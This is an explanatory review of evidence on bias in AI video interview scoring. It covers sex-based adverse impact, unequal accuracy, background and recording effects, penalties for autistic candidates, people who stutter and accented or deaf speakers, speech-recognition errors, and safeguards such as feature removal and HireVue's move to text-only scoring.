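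The researchers report only rates and ratios, but these counts closely reproduce their figures:

| Selected by | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 32 of 317 (10%) | 19 of 190 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Model's predictions | 36 of 317 (11%) | 15 of 190 (8%) | .70 |

The two rates are practically equal under the human ratings, but under the model their ratio is (15/190) / (36/317), or .70, which fails the four-fifths rule. The rounded percentages would give 8 / 11, or .73, so employers should calculate the ratio from the actual counts.

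So few people were selected that a small change could reverse the result. If two of the 36 selected women had been men, the ratio would have been .83 and the model would have passed. The difference between the two selection rates is also not statistically significant.

A larger test could still produce a worse ratio. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both sexes, a gap of .37 gives a ratio of about .51 when the employer selects the top 10% and about .74 when it selects the top half. The same model can therefore look much fairer when an employer rejects fewer candidates, which is why Booth and colleagues recommend checking several cut-offs.

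### Narrow samples and unequal accuracy

Features that correlate with high ratings in one group may not in another. For example, Booth and colleagues note that a system trained only on White candidates could miss signs of competence that are more common in other groups, and reward behaviour that signals competence only among White candidates.

This problem can exist even when average scores are equal. In *Training on the Job*, Muralidhar, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) recorded 169 mock interviews in which 100 students at a Swiss hospitality school applied for an internship at a high-end hotel. Five psychology students rated the first two minutes of each interview, and software measured the applicants' speech, nods and movement. Muralidhar and colleagues report no significant difference between men's and women's ratings, but they did find a difference in accuracy. Booth and colleagues nevertheless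 cite the study as one in which automated assessments often rated men substantially higher.

Nonverbal cues predicted 44% of the variation in the overall impression in interviews with men and 6% in interviews with women (correlations of roughly .66 and .25). Among 100 men, about 36 of the 50 with the highest predictions would also be in the upper half of the actual ratings. Among 100 women, about 29 of the top 50 would be, compared with 25 by chance. An employer using such predictions would therefore overlook more highly rated women than highly rated men, even if it invited equal numbers of each.

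Women made up 57 of the 100 students, so a shortage of women does not explain the low accuracy. The cues were less closely related to women's ratings than to men's. Measures of loudness correlated with the overall impression at .42 to .50 for men but only .17 to .26 for women. Men who talked for a larger share of the interview made a better impression (.35), but the relationship was not significant for women. Muralidhar and colleagues suggest that raters saw loud, sustained speech as powerful in men because it fits a stereotype, and expected less of it from women.

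A single model trained on both sexes would probably weight loudness somewhere between the two patterns. It would then score loud women higher, and loud men lower, than human raters would. Developers have to report accuracy separately for each group to detect this.

As in the MIT test, a student's two interviews could fall on different sides of the split. This may have inflated accuracy for both sexes, but it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy was so much higher for men.

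Sample size is a more plausible explanation for a difference between languages. The cues predicted 32% of the variation in the overall impression for the 130 interviews in French and 14% for the 39 in English. But Muralidhar and colleagues also note that the raters were not native English speakers. They may have judged the English interviews less consistently, which would limit any model's accuracy even if it had more interviews to learn from.

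Small groups also make unequal accuracy hard to detect. *AVI-Personality* sets aside 130 people for testing. Of the 646 people in the dataset, 467 are White, 73 Black and 30 Asian, so a test group with the same proportions would include about 15 Black and 6 Asian candidates. If a model's scores correlated at .50 with the ratings of 15 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −.02 to .81. A developer could therefore report good overall accuracy without knowing whether the model works for Black candidates.

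### Recording conditions

Poor equipment can affect a score through the labels, which are the human ratings a system learns from. In *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018) made two versions of each interview with four actors playing applicants for a legal secretary job. One version was clear, and the other had frozen images, distorted lighting and background static, though every word remained audible. In two experiments, 193 people watched all four candidates, two in clear videos and two in degraded ones, and rated how hireable each was from 1 to 10.

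Raters gave candidates in clear videos an average score of 6.91, compared with 6.33 for those in degraded ones. Of the raters whose favourite candidates all had the same video quality, 64% favoured someone in a clear video. In the second experiment, the researchers warned raters not to let video quality influence them, but the gap was about as large as in the first. The raters were ordinary internet users, and professional recruiters might do better. If they don't, a developer who tells raters to ignore a bad connection will still get biased labels.

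Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl found in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment* (2025) that distorted sound alone can have a similar effect. Scientific American reports that more than 5,100 people took part and that the effect appeared for both human and computer-generated voices. A computer-generated voice has no speaker whose carelessness could explain the poor sound, so the lower ratings cannot all reflect real differences between speakers.

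A model trained on such ratings can learn to penalize static or a blurred picture. This may also increase differences between groups, because people in rural areas or with less money are more likely to have slow connections or old computers, as Fiechter and colleagues point out.

Recording conditions can also change the measurements. In a dark room, software may miss a smile that a person would see. Leong and colleagues had to discard about 10% of their data because of problems such as undetected faces in dim light and unexpected audio clips, so their results apply only to people whose recordings the software could process. An employer cannot simply drop the other candidates. Booth and colleagues add that face recognition software tends to be less accurate for Black people than for White people, so the same dim room could cause more errors for Black candidates.

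In 2021, journalists at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested how appearance and background affected the personality profiles produced by commercial software from the Munich start-up Retorio. The software analysed applicants' voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. According to Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023), the team made several hundred video clips in two ways. An actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, with the same words and manner each time. Video producers also altered recordings of a diverse group of people, changing one thing at a time.

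The software sometimes scored the same person's personality very differently when only the background changed. The producers edited the background in existing recordings, so the candidate's words, voice and expression were identical in every version and the background must have caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence that the software uses the background as a shortcut than a correlation between backgrounds and scores would be. The test does not show whether any employer rejected someone because of these scores, and the product may have changed since 2021.

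*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) cites evidence that headscarves and visible background items change personality scores in video analysis, and warns that this disproportionately affects marginalized candidates.

Human raters may be less sensitive to backgrounds than this software was. Scott and Roulin (2024), in *Does Background Type and Blurring Affect Performance Ratings in Video Interviews?*, showed recorded interviews to 276 people with hiring experience. Neither the type of room (home office or bedroom) nor blurring the background detectably affected applicants' scores, but the quality of their answers did. However, *Opportunities and challenges of asynchronous video interviews* cites research by Cook and colleagues in which plants and bookshelves made people seem more credible and competent. Raters may pay less attention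 to the room when they have answers to compare.

A model's scores can depend on the video background even if the raters' scores did not, for instance if highly rated candidates happened to sit in brighter rooms. The same could happen with headscarves if very few people in the training data wore one and their ratings were unusually high or low.

*Bias in the background?* points out that a candidate's home can reveal stigmatizing characteristics that are usually invisible, so the background can also act as a proxy for them. A religious picture or a child's cot might show an interviewer something the candidate would not have mentioned, and software that processes the whole image receives the same information.

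### Shortcut or valid cue?

A cue can differ between groups without being a shortcut. Booth and colleagues cite professional testing standards, under which a difference in average scores does not by itself prove bias. For example, a tape measure that shows men are taller than women on average is working properly. A measure is biased if people with the same true level of a quality get systematically different scores because they belong to different groups.

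Nobody knows the true level of a trait being judged in an interview, and human ratings can't establish it if their accuracy is in doubt. Other evidence sometimes helps. In *AVI-Personality*, gender accounted for about 18% of the remaining variation in psychologists' ratings of candidates' emotionality, and 13% in the candidates' own questionnaires. The psychologists therefore probably did not invent most of the gender gap. But candidates may describe themselves according to the same stereotypes, so the agreement doesn't prove that the whole difference is real.

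Whether a cue is valid also depends on the job. Clear speech matters for someone who gives safety instructions by telephone, but much less for someone who checks accounts. Loudness might matter for a tour guide, but recorded loudness also depends on the microphone and the candidate's distance from it. A bookshelf behind the candidate isn't a valid cue for any of these jobs, even if candidates with bookshelves get better ratings.

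Vocal pitch is harder to classify because, as Booth and colleagues note, voice features probably contain both relevant information and information about sex. Varying one's pitch may help a teacher hold a class's attention, while average pitch mostly separates men from women. One check is to analyse each sex separately. If, for example, higher average pitch went with better performance among 200 employees, but not among the 100 women or the 100 men taken separately, pitch would predict performance only because it indicates sex. A model that used it would then rate a man with a high-pitched voice more highly because his pitch is more typical of women. If the relationship held within both groups, pitch might carry something relevant to the work. The check requires an independent measure of performance, since within-group correlations with interview ratings could reflect which voices raters prefer.

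## Which candidates are marked down for how they speak and move?

Human raters give lower ratings to people who stutter than to fluent speakers. In one experiment, raters preferred non-autistic candidates when they watched videos but autistic candidates when they read transcripts of the same speeches. Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with people who stutter, deaf people and people who speak with any of a wide range of accents, but the studies measured errors in transcripts, not the effect on interview scores.

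### Autistic candidates

Autistic people may differ from others in eye contact, facial expression, gestures and tone of voice. They may also find it harder to work out what an interviewer wants from a vague question. Researchers therefore have to separate a candidate's manner from the quality of their answers.

Whelpley and May (2022) showed some raters a video and gave others a transcript. According to *Evidence of Bias in Job Interviews* (Summerlin, 2023), 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic students each gave a five-minute speech as if applying for their dream job. The 151 raters who watched videos were more willing to hire the non-autistic candidates, while the 158 who read transcripts were more willing to hire the autistic ones.

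Both groups of raters judged the same words, so the candidates' appearance, voice or movements must have caused the reversal. The video raters also considered both groups of candidates equally qualified. This is strong evidence that candidates were marked down for their manner, although the raters were students and nobody interviewed the candidates.

*Perceptions of autistic and non-autistic adults in employment interviews* (Norris, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found a milder pattern in full mock interviews with 14 autistic and 18 non-autistic adults. Ninety people, most with some interviewing experience, each watched one candidate and read the transcript of another. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

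| Rating | Transcript | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, non-autistic candidates | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| Confidence, autistic candidates | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| Communication, non-autistic candidates | 1.57 | 2.36 |
| Communication, autistic candidates | 1.17 | 1.40 |

Video widened the gap in communication ratings here from 0.40 to 0.96 points. It significantly raised the non-autistic candidates' ratings and did not lower those of the autistic candidates. For the other seven qualities, including competence and likeability, the effect of video did not differ significantly between the groups. The raters did not say whether they would hire anyone.

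A separate group of 90 people with little interviewing experience rated the candidates' behaviour. They found the autistic candidates' eye contact and gestures less natural and their voices more monotonous, but their ratings of facial expression did not differ significantly. These ratings are impressions rather than measurements, so a rater who already finds someone awkward may describe that person's eye contact as unnatural.

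*The Behavioral Presentation of Autistic Adults in a Forensic Interview* coded eye contact, repetitive movements and other behaviours in 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic witnesses and found no significant differences between the groups. *How Long Does it Last?* (May, Whelpley and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that observers react to an autistic person's overall presentation rather than to any single behaviour. Coaching autistic candidates to make more eye contact may therefore achieve little.

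All this evidence concerns human judges, so we can only infer whether automated scoring causes harm. A model trained on the judges' ratings could learn the same preference, even if eye contact is not one of its inputs.

### When the question is part of the problem

When judged on transcripts alone, autistic candidates did better than the others in Whelpley and May's study but tended to do worse in the study that used full interviews. Norris and colleagues suggest that Whelpley and May may have helped the autistic students by telling candidates exactly what to talk about and giving them time to prepare.

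Maras, Norris and colleagues (2020), in *Ameliorating the disadvantage for autistic job seekers*, tested whether clearer questions help. They interviewed 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ. Four people with substantial recruiting experience read the transcripts without knowing who was autistic. They rated the autistic candidates' answers 3.41 out of 5 on average and the others' 3.91 (d = 1.03). The researchers later reused some of the interview recordings in the comparison of video and transcripts.

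The recruiters could not see or hear the candidates, so gaze and tone of voice cannot explain this gap. They most often wanted examples and more relevant detail, so the researchers rewrote the questions to ask for these. For example, they split a question about a candidate's strengths into one asking what the strengths were and another asking how the candidate had used them at work or in education. Candidates also had the questions in front of them on paper.

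About six months later, 21 people from each group returned and answered a different set of questions in the new format. Both groups improved, and the autistic candidates improved more. Among those who took part both times, the gap fell from d = 0.85 to d = 0.62.

The remaining gap narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), but that does not show that the new questions removed it. A study with about 20 people in each group would detect a true difference of 0.62 only about half the time. Recruiters also still rated the autistic candidates lower for confidence, communication, likeability and how easy they would be to work with.

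No candidate answered the old style of question twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Practice alone could have narrowed the gap only if it helped autistic candidates more than non-autistic ones. The gap may also have narrowed because the non-autistic candidates started closer to the top of the scale and had less room to improve. Even so, the study gives employers good reason to ask clearer questions, because both groups found the new questions clearer and gave better answers.

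Telling interviewers about the diagnosis may also help. May and colleagues gave 301 people about half an hour of video training on autism. Two weeks or two months later, they watched Whelpley and May's recordings and were told before each one whether the candidate was autistic. They still found the autistic candidates more awkward than the others but were just as willing to hire them. However, people who remember the training and know the diagnosis can guess what the researchers hope to find.

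Disclosure also carries risks outside experiments. May and colleagues cite a survey of 238 autistic adults in which only a third of those who had told their supervisors they were autistic rated the effect positively.

### Smiling and gaze across cultures

Candidates who grew up with different norms for smiling or eye contact could face a similar penalty. For example, a candidate from a place where smiling has negative associations may smile less in an interview elsewhere, and the interviewer may think they are unfriendly.

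That harm is plausible, but in the closest experiment, by Renier and colleagues, observers judged unexpressive Indian candidates less harshly than unexpressive Swiss ones, perhaps because they made allowances for a difference they expected. The experiment tested only how observers react to a face, not how Swiss and Indian candidates behave.

Software includes this allowance only if its training labels do, so a model trained on ratings from one country may apply that country's preferences to candidates in another. Wang and colleagues had a good result with Chinese hotel employees, but they had first retrained their system's scoring component there, so the result does not rule this out.

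### People who stutter

Stuttering is a speech disorder in which a person repeats or stretches sounds, or cannot get a word out. In *I stammer*, Inwang recalls an interviewer who recommended reading a newspaper aloud every morning to help with it.

Perez, Newman and Walmer (2025), in *Acknowledging a Stutter Affects the Impression One Makes in a Job Interview*, tested how a stutter affects human judges' ratings. Two actors performed scripted interviews of two to three minutes, with and without a stutter. Each of the 53 students in the analysis watched one fluent candidate and one who stuttered. For some students, the candidate who stuttered mentioned it at the start. The students rated each candidate from 1 to 7 on the impression they made and on how likely the student would be to offer them the job.

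| Average of the two ratings | Fluent candidate | Candidate who stutters |
|---|---|---|
| Stutter not mentioned | 5.71 | 4.38 |
| Stutter mentioned | 5.02 | 5.08 |

Stuttering lowered candidates' ratings by 1.33 points when they did not mention it. This is a large penalty for a difference in delivery, although the candidates were actors imitating a stutter and the raters were students.

Perez and colleagues conclude that acknowledging the stutter removed the penalty, but only half of the change came from better ratings for the candidate who stuttered. The other half came from lower ratings for the fluent candidate, who had done nothing differently. On the question about offering the job, the candidate who stuttered gained 0.29 points and the fluent candidate lost 0.86.

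The students who heard the acknowledgement may have been stricter raters, in which case mentioning the stutter helped more than these gains suggest. Or hearing about the stutter may have made them judge the fluent candidate more harshly, in which case mentioning it helped less. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and earlier studies of acknowledgement had mixed results.

Listeners also penalise people who actually stutter, not just actors. In *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter*, listeners heard people read aloud and judged those who stutter to be less intelligent, less likeable and more anxious, even when the researchers did not draw attention to speech disorders. The speakers were reading, so listeners could not have been responding to weaker answers.

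Career advice may keep some people who stutter from reaching the interview. Binghamton University's *Binghamton researchers explore how stuttering bias affects career advice* (2025) describes a survey of 192 staff and students, who tended to advise people who stutter against becoming judges, lawyers or doctors. Respondents who regularly gave career advice answered much like the others.

Software can fail at an earlier stage, when it turns speech into text. Researchers measure these errors with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says 100 words and the software gets ten wrong, omits five and adds five, the rate is 20%.

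In *J-j-j-just Stutter*, Sridhar and Wu (2025) tested OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, on about 2,600 podcast clips of people who stutter. The newer of the two versions tested had an error rate of 23% for fluent clips and 42% for stuttered ones, even when the researchers did not require it to transcribe repetitions. The clips were three seconds long, which gave the model little context and probably raised both rates.

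Whisper also invented text. The older version did so in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones, and the newer version in 2.9% and 0.9%. When one speaker stuttered on "earth", the newer version wrote a string of pig noises. A single invented phrase could make a sensible answer look absurd, though these versions date from 2022 and 2023 and current systems may do better.

The newer version often leaves out repeated sounds. Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, object to losing repeated words because they think people should be able to choose how a transcript represents their speech. But a candidate scored from an accurate transcript without the stutter might be judged more fairly than by a human interviewer who hears it.

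### Accents and second languages

An accent can affect both how people judge a candidate and how the interview is transcribed. The research on essentialist beliefs linked judgements of employability to how hard a speaker is to follow, and that difficulty depends partly on the listener's expectations. Perez and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners rated a professor's speech as clearer when he mentioned his strong accent before the lecture.

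*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares the word error rates of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems for four groups in the Pacific Northwest, including the Yakama, an Indigenous people of the region.

| System | White | Black | Chicanx | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
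| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

Error rates depend heavily on the system. Amazon's system made slightly fewer errors with Chicanx speakers than Apple's made with white speakers. But candidates for the same job usually go through the same system, and Amazon's error rate for Chicanx speakers was nearly twice its rate for white speakers.

Newer systems have not reliably closed such gaps. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that produced the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English. These gaps are larger than those for a typical accent because each comparison used the accent with the most errors.

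The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap has to reach about .50 to be significant, so the researchers could have missed a moderate improvement in the others. In one of the two sets that improved, the system that did best with Vietnamese English still had a gap of 10 points.

Automatic speech recognition systems tend to transcribe speakers less accurately the more their first language differs from English. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) found this pattern with four models in five of six datasets. The exception was Fair-Speech, whose speakers were recruited in the United States. Four listeners who tried to tell its native speakers from its second-language speakers were right only 59% of the time.

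*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) also reports that several non-native groups had fewer errors than average, but it uses the same dataset. The exception may mean that recognition depends on how strong a speaker's accent is rather than on whether English is their first language. An employer cannot assume that every second-language speaker will get a worse transcript.

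A bad transcript does not always produce a bad score. In a 200-word answer, a candidate with a 10% transcription error rate will have about 20 errors, and one with a 20% rate will have about 40. The errors may have little effect on a language model's score in either case, since *Measuring What Matters* found that spelling mistakes had little effect unless they were very frequent. But speech recognition often replaces one real word with another, which can be harder to detect than a misspelling. If "I led the team" becomes "I left the team", the sentence is still correct English but no longer describes an achievement. To measure the harm, researchers would need to score the same answers from automatic and corrected transcripts.

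A human listener or a model that penalizes fillers would also tend to mark candidates down for speaking a second language. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites research in which second-language learners used fillers at more than twice the rate of native speakers. Transcription may hide some of these fillers, since the same paper cites a test in which Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words.

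### Deaf candidates and the Intuit complaint

Some deaf candidates speak, often with an accent that speech recognition handles poorly. Others sign, and their interpreter may say "um" or add "I think" while working out how to phrase an answer. The interviewer may attribute this hesitation to the candidate, and software that scores the recording could do the same. The research on fillers and hedging makes this harm plausible but did not include interpreted interviews.

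A complaint against two US companies, the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue, describes how several of these problems could affect one person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed it on March 19, 2025 with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, according to Public Justice (2025), one of the groups. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman who had worked for Intuit over several tax seasons.

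ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives the account of D.K., who had spent three seasons in a lead role supporting about 400 tax associates and had received a bonus every year. In 2024, her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to complete an automated video interview on HireVue's platform, although D.K. had warned a colleague responsible for accessibility that it might exclude disabled applicants.

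D.K. asked for captions written by a person. Intuit told her that the platform had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her web browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her application in August 2024. She later received feedback to give more concise and direct answers and to "practice active listening".

The ACLU argues that HireVue's speech recognition probably transcribed her answers badly and that this lowered her score. It cites research in which several systems performed ten times worse with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, getting about half their words wrong. It also argues that the software is likely to work less well for speakers of Indigenous varieties of English.

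These are allegations, and the evidence for them varies. The complaint about captions is about whether D.K. could understand the questions, so it does not depend on how anyone scored her answers. The claim about scoring is an inference, because the ACLU states that HireVue's platform can generate scores automatically but presents no transcript or score from D.K.'s interview. D.K. believed the feedback was automated because of its generic wording and return address.

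The ACLU gives a more direct example from D.K.'s earlier work at Intuit. The company used software to check how closely employees followed scripts on calls, and she scored lower on this measure than on others. In a meeting with her manager, she learned that the software was missing some of her words. Customers had rated her well, but Intuit moved her from telephone calls to written chat. If this account is right, customers understood her better than the software did.

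The case also shows a limit of models that score only words, such as the HireVue models that Liff and colleagues built. Software must still transcribe the candidate's speech, and transcription errors can affect the score. To test the claim about D.K., an investigator would need to find out whether Intuit used automated scores for this job. If it did, the investigator could correct the transcript of her answers and rescore them.

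## Which safeguards work, and what does the law require?

The best-supported safeguards are to score only what candidates say and to remove features that reveal their sex. In the main test, both made scores fairer between men and women and only slightly less accurate. Neither protects candidates whose speech the software transcribes badly. EU law bans software that infers candidates' emotions from their faces or voices, but may still allow software that counts their smiles. The US laws covered here ban neither practice, but they can make an employer liable if the scores discriminate.

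### Removing features that reveal sex

*Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) used mock interviews in which 733 people, mostly students, answered six questions for a team leader job. The 511 interviews in the team's other paper probably come from the same collection. At least three trained raters scored each person's hireability. The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women with almost identical average ratings, so that a gap between the sexes in the model's scores could not simply reflect a gap in the ratings.

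They trained models on candidates' words, their voices, their faces and movements, and all three together. In the table, accuracy is the rank correlation with the human ratings. The next column shows how well a model could predict a candidate's sex from the same features, measured as an AUC, where .50 is chance. The accuracy gap is the correlation for women minus the correlation for men. The adverse impact ratio assumes an employer selects the top 10% of candidates.

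| Features | Accuracy | Guessing sex | Accuracy gap | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | .45 | .73 | .04 | .87 |
| Voice | .35 | .99 | .07 | .87 |
| Face and movement | .16 | .79 | .15 | .52 |
| All three | .46 | .98 | .09 | .76 |
| Words, reduced | .36 | .51 | .01 | .85 |
| All three, reduced | .38 | .51 | .00 | .87 |

Adding vocal and facial cues to candidates' words hardly improved accuracy, but it allowed a model to identify a candidate's sex almost perfectly and doubled the accuracy gap.

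To build the reduced models, the researchers trained a model to guess sex, deleted the ten features that helped it most, and repeated this until it did no better than chance. Removing these features eliminated the accuracy gap in the combined model and lowered its accuracy from .46 to .38. Among 100 candidates, about 31 of the model's top 50 would then be in the upper half of the human ratings, compared with about 33 before.

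The procedure Booth and colleagues used deleted about a third of the word features, 117 of the 125 voice features and all 250 visual features. The reduced "combined" model therefore contained about 3,760 word features, eight voice features and no visual ones. Booth and colleagues conclude that this model, which began with all three channels, offers the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its results mainly support using words.

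Only one of the adverse impact ratios, the .52 for face and movement, is clearly worse than a random draw would produce. If an employer selected 10% of the 524 people (52) at random, the ratio would average about .82 and would fall below .80, the limit under the four-fifths rule, nearly half the time.

The researchers also tried standardizing each feature separately for men and women, which meant comparing a man's pitch only with other men's. This made sex harder to guess from the voice (.99 fell to .69) but easier to guess from words (.73 rose to .99). They attribute the second result to differences in how men and women use language, but the method itself may be responsible. If women say "team" more often than men, standardizing turns a count of zero into a different number for each sex, so a model could identify a candidate's sex from words the candidate never used. Booth and colleagues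 advise against the method and note that the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 outlaws adjusting test scores by group.

Removing features from a model protects only the groups that developers checked. O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA, 2021), which audited HireVue, points out that employers often do not collect applicants' disability status, religion or national origin. Developers can't delete the features that reveal a stutter or hearing loss if they don't know which people in their data have these conditions. A more powerful model might also detect sex from the remaining features.

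Adding channels may not always make a model less fair. In *FairSSL*, Cheong, Mogharabin and colleagues (2026) describe the findings so far as contradictory or inconclusive. Their method for combining channels improved fairness without reducing accuracy, but they tested it on health data, not interviews.

### Letting experts choose the features

Developers can also restrict a model to features with a plausible link to the quality it scores. For *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020) collected 5,845 videos from 810 jobseekers in India, the UK, the US and several other European countries. At least five raters scored each video for positive emotion, confidence and engagement. Five experts in organizational psychology then decided which facial movements and head positions could indicate each quality. For example, they accepted an upward curl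 of the lips as a sign of positive emotion but rejected puckered lips.

The table compares this restricted model with a neural network that could use any pattern in the recordings. The figures are correlations with the raters' scores.

| Quality | Expert-chosen facial features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | .57 | .65 |
| Confidence | .68 | .66 |
| Engagement | .68 | .66 |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy for confidence or engagement. For positive emotion, the restricted model was less accurate, and its scores correlated as strongly with the raters' scores for engagement (.58) as with their scores for positive emotion, so it did not isolate that quality. Singhania and colleagues therefore chose the neural network for positive emotion and the restricted model for the other two.

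However, the experts reviewed only the facial features. Almost 2,000 voice measurements went into the process unreviewed because people cannot interpret them. The researchers report that voice mattered most for the confidence score, which therefore depends mainly on features that no expert had checked for plausibility.

The model's errors differed little by sex or race. The largest difference, between racial groups on ratings of confidence, was about 23% of a standard deviation. But comparing the model with human ratings cannot reveal a bias that the raters shared. Singhania and colleagues reduced the risk of shared bias by recruiting 31 raters of different races. They then excluded raters who often disagreed with the rest, which may have removed some people who understood certain candidates' expressions better than the majority did.

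The adverse impact ratios were acceptable, but the test was lenient because the model rejected only the bottom third of candidates. The researchers suggest that employers could lower the cut-off for a group with larger errors or lower it for everyone. In the US, lowering it for only one group would conflict with the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

At three companies in India and China, the scores' correlations with job offers or hireability ratings ranged from .12 to .52. The researchers, who worked for a company that sells assessments, had not yet tested whether the scores predicted job performance.

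### Why HireVue stopped analysing faces

HireVue used to include facial expressions in its scores. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias (EPIC, 2021).

HireVue removed visual analysis from its new assessments in early 2020 and announced this in January 2021. Zuloaga (2021) says in *Industry leadership* that the company dropped it because software had become so much better at analysing language that nonverbal data no longer added significant predictive power.

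In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021), Zuloaga, then HireVue's chief data scientist, said that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Kahn does not explain how the company calculated these percentages. If they are shares of the variation that a model explains, even the 4% would raise a correlation with job performance only from about .235 to .240. HireVue's chief executive told Kahn that such a small gain was not worth the concerns about bias, so public criticism also seems to have played a part in the decision to drop facial monitoring.

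Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reports that HireVue was still analysing candidates' intonation after the decision. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) now rules out tone of voice, as well as facial expressions, body language and background, at least for its AI-scored interviews.

HireVue now scores these interviews by transcribing each answer, converting the transcript into numbers with a language model, and using another model to turn those numbers into a score for a competency such as adaptability. The company reports an average correlation of .69 between these scores and expert ratings across 99,411 answers. Training penalizes the scoring model for score differences between demographic groups as well as for inaccurate scores. Developers can use this penalty instead of deleting features, but both methods require them to know each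 person's demographic group.

### What a transcript still contains

A model that receives only text cannot directly raise a candidate's score for smiling or lower it for a high-pitched voice. This is an improvement, but the text still contains traces of how the candidate speaks.

An accurate transcript includes hedges such as "I think", and the language models in the benchmark on hedging gave hedged answers lower scores. Whether the transcript includes an "um" depends on the transcription software. The test by Booth and colleagues showed that a candidate's words also contain information about their sex.

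Speech recognition errors are a bigger problem for some candidates. An accent can change the transcript that HireVue's models score, although the models themselves receive only text and, as the company says, do not consider accent or dialect. HireVue reports that its transcription software gets fewer than 10% of English words wrong on average, but the error rate could be much higher for some candidates. For example, if it were 8% for nine tenths of candidates and 25% for the rest, the average would be 9.7%. According to Kahn, ORCAA's audit recommended that HireVue investigate how its system treats different accents.

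HireVue says that quiet audio, background noise or a very short answer can make a transcript unusable, and that one unusable answer can leave the whole interview unscored. Withholding a score is safer than scoring a faulty transcript. But Kahn reports that candidates from minority groups more often gave very short answers, so the software sent a disproportionate number of their interviews to human reviewers. Whether this harmed them depends on how carefully and how soon someone watched the recordings.

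An employer also needs to check which product it is buying. HireVue's conversational AI interviews can include an English test, which HireVue says scores fluency and pronunciation from the audio. Such a test may be appropriate for hiring an interpreter, but it uses vocal cues that HireVue's other interviews exclude.

### Better training labels

Removing nonverbal features from a model's inputs does not remove their influence on its training labels. If raters watch a video, a candidate's stutter or lack of eye contact can lower the rating even though the model later receives only the words. The model may then learn to give lower scores to wording that is more common among people the raters disliked. Having raters score corrected transcripts instead would prevent this, and Whelpley and May's experiment with autistic candidates suggests it could change the labels considerably.

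For jobs where delivery matters, clear scoring standards are the usual remedy. HireVue's raters use scales that describe what a poor, average or excellent answer contains. The raters in the study by Booth and colleagues trained for one to two hours. They discussed what hireability meant, scored practice interviews and talked through their disagreements. The reliability of their averaged ratings was still only .67, which corresponds to about .34 for a single rater if four people rated each candidate. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we cannot tell how much the training helped. Leong and colleagues caution that human bias remains a source of error in interviews, even though structured interviews consistently outperform unstructured ones.

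Instead of using interview ratings, developers could train a model on how well people did the job, which is what employers want to know. But getting enough data is difficult. An employer that hires 50 people a year for a job would need almost four years to collect data on the 194 people needed to reliably detect a correlation of .20 between a score and job performance. Training a model with thousands of features would require far more people. The data would also share the weaknesses of earlier studies of job performance, which mostly cover people who were hired and often rely on supervisors' ratings.

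### Telling candidates what the software scores

Candidates who don't know how software will judge them may change their behaviour in ways that make the interview less informative. *From Opacity to Transparency* (Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports eight studies, including two main experiments. Candidates who expected AI to evaluate them reported more stress and deception, such as exaggerating their qualifications, than those who expected a human evaluator.

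Explaining the process brought both back to about the level of candidates who expected a human. According to *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026), the researchers told one group that the system would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and that it would rate teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality.

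Employers often keep such criteria secret because they expect candidates to exploit them. Lakhiwal told Melancon that earlier research had found candidates doing this. The new results show that disclosure can reduce exaggeration, but candidates can still adjust their behaviour to fit the criteria without exaggerating. Someone who learns that the software analyses facial expressions may smile more.

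The risk therefore depends on what the software scores. If an employer explains that it wants a specific example of resolving a disagreement, candidates who respond to this will give more useful answers, but if it explains that it counts smiles, candidates will smile more and their smiles will reveal less about each of them. How an employer presents the AI may also matter. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces on job candidate*, a field study of real applicants, found that different interfaces increased or decreased both honest and deceptive attempts to make a good impression.

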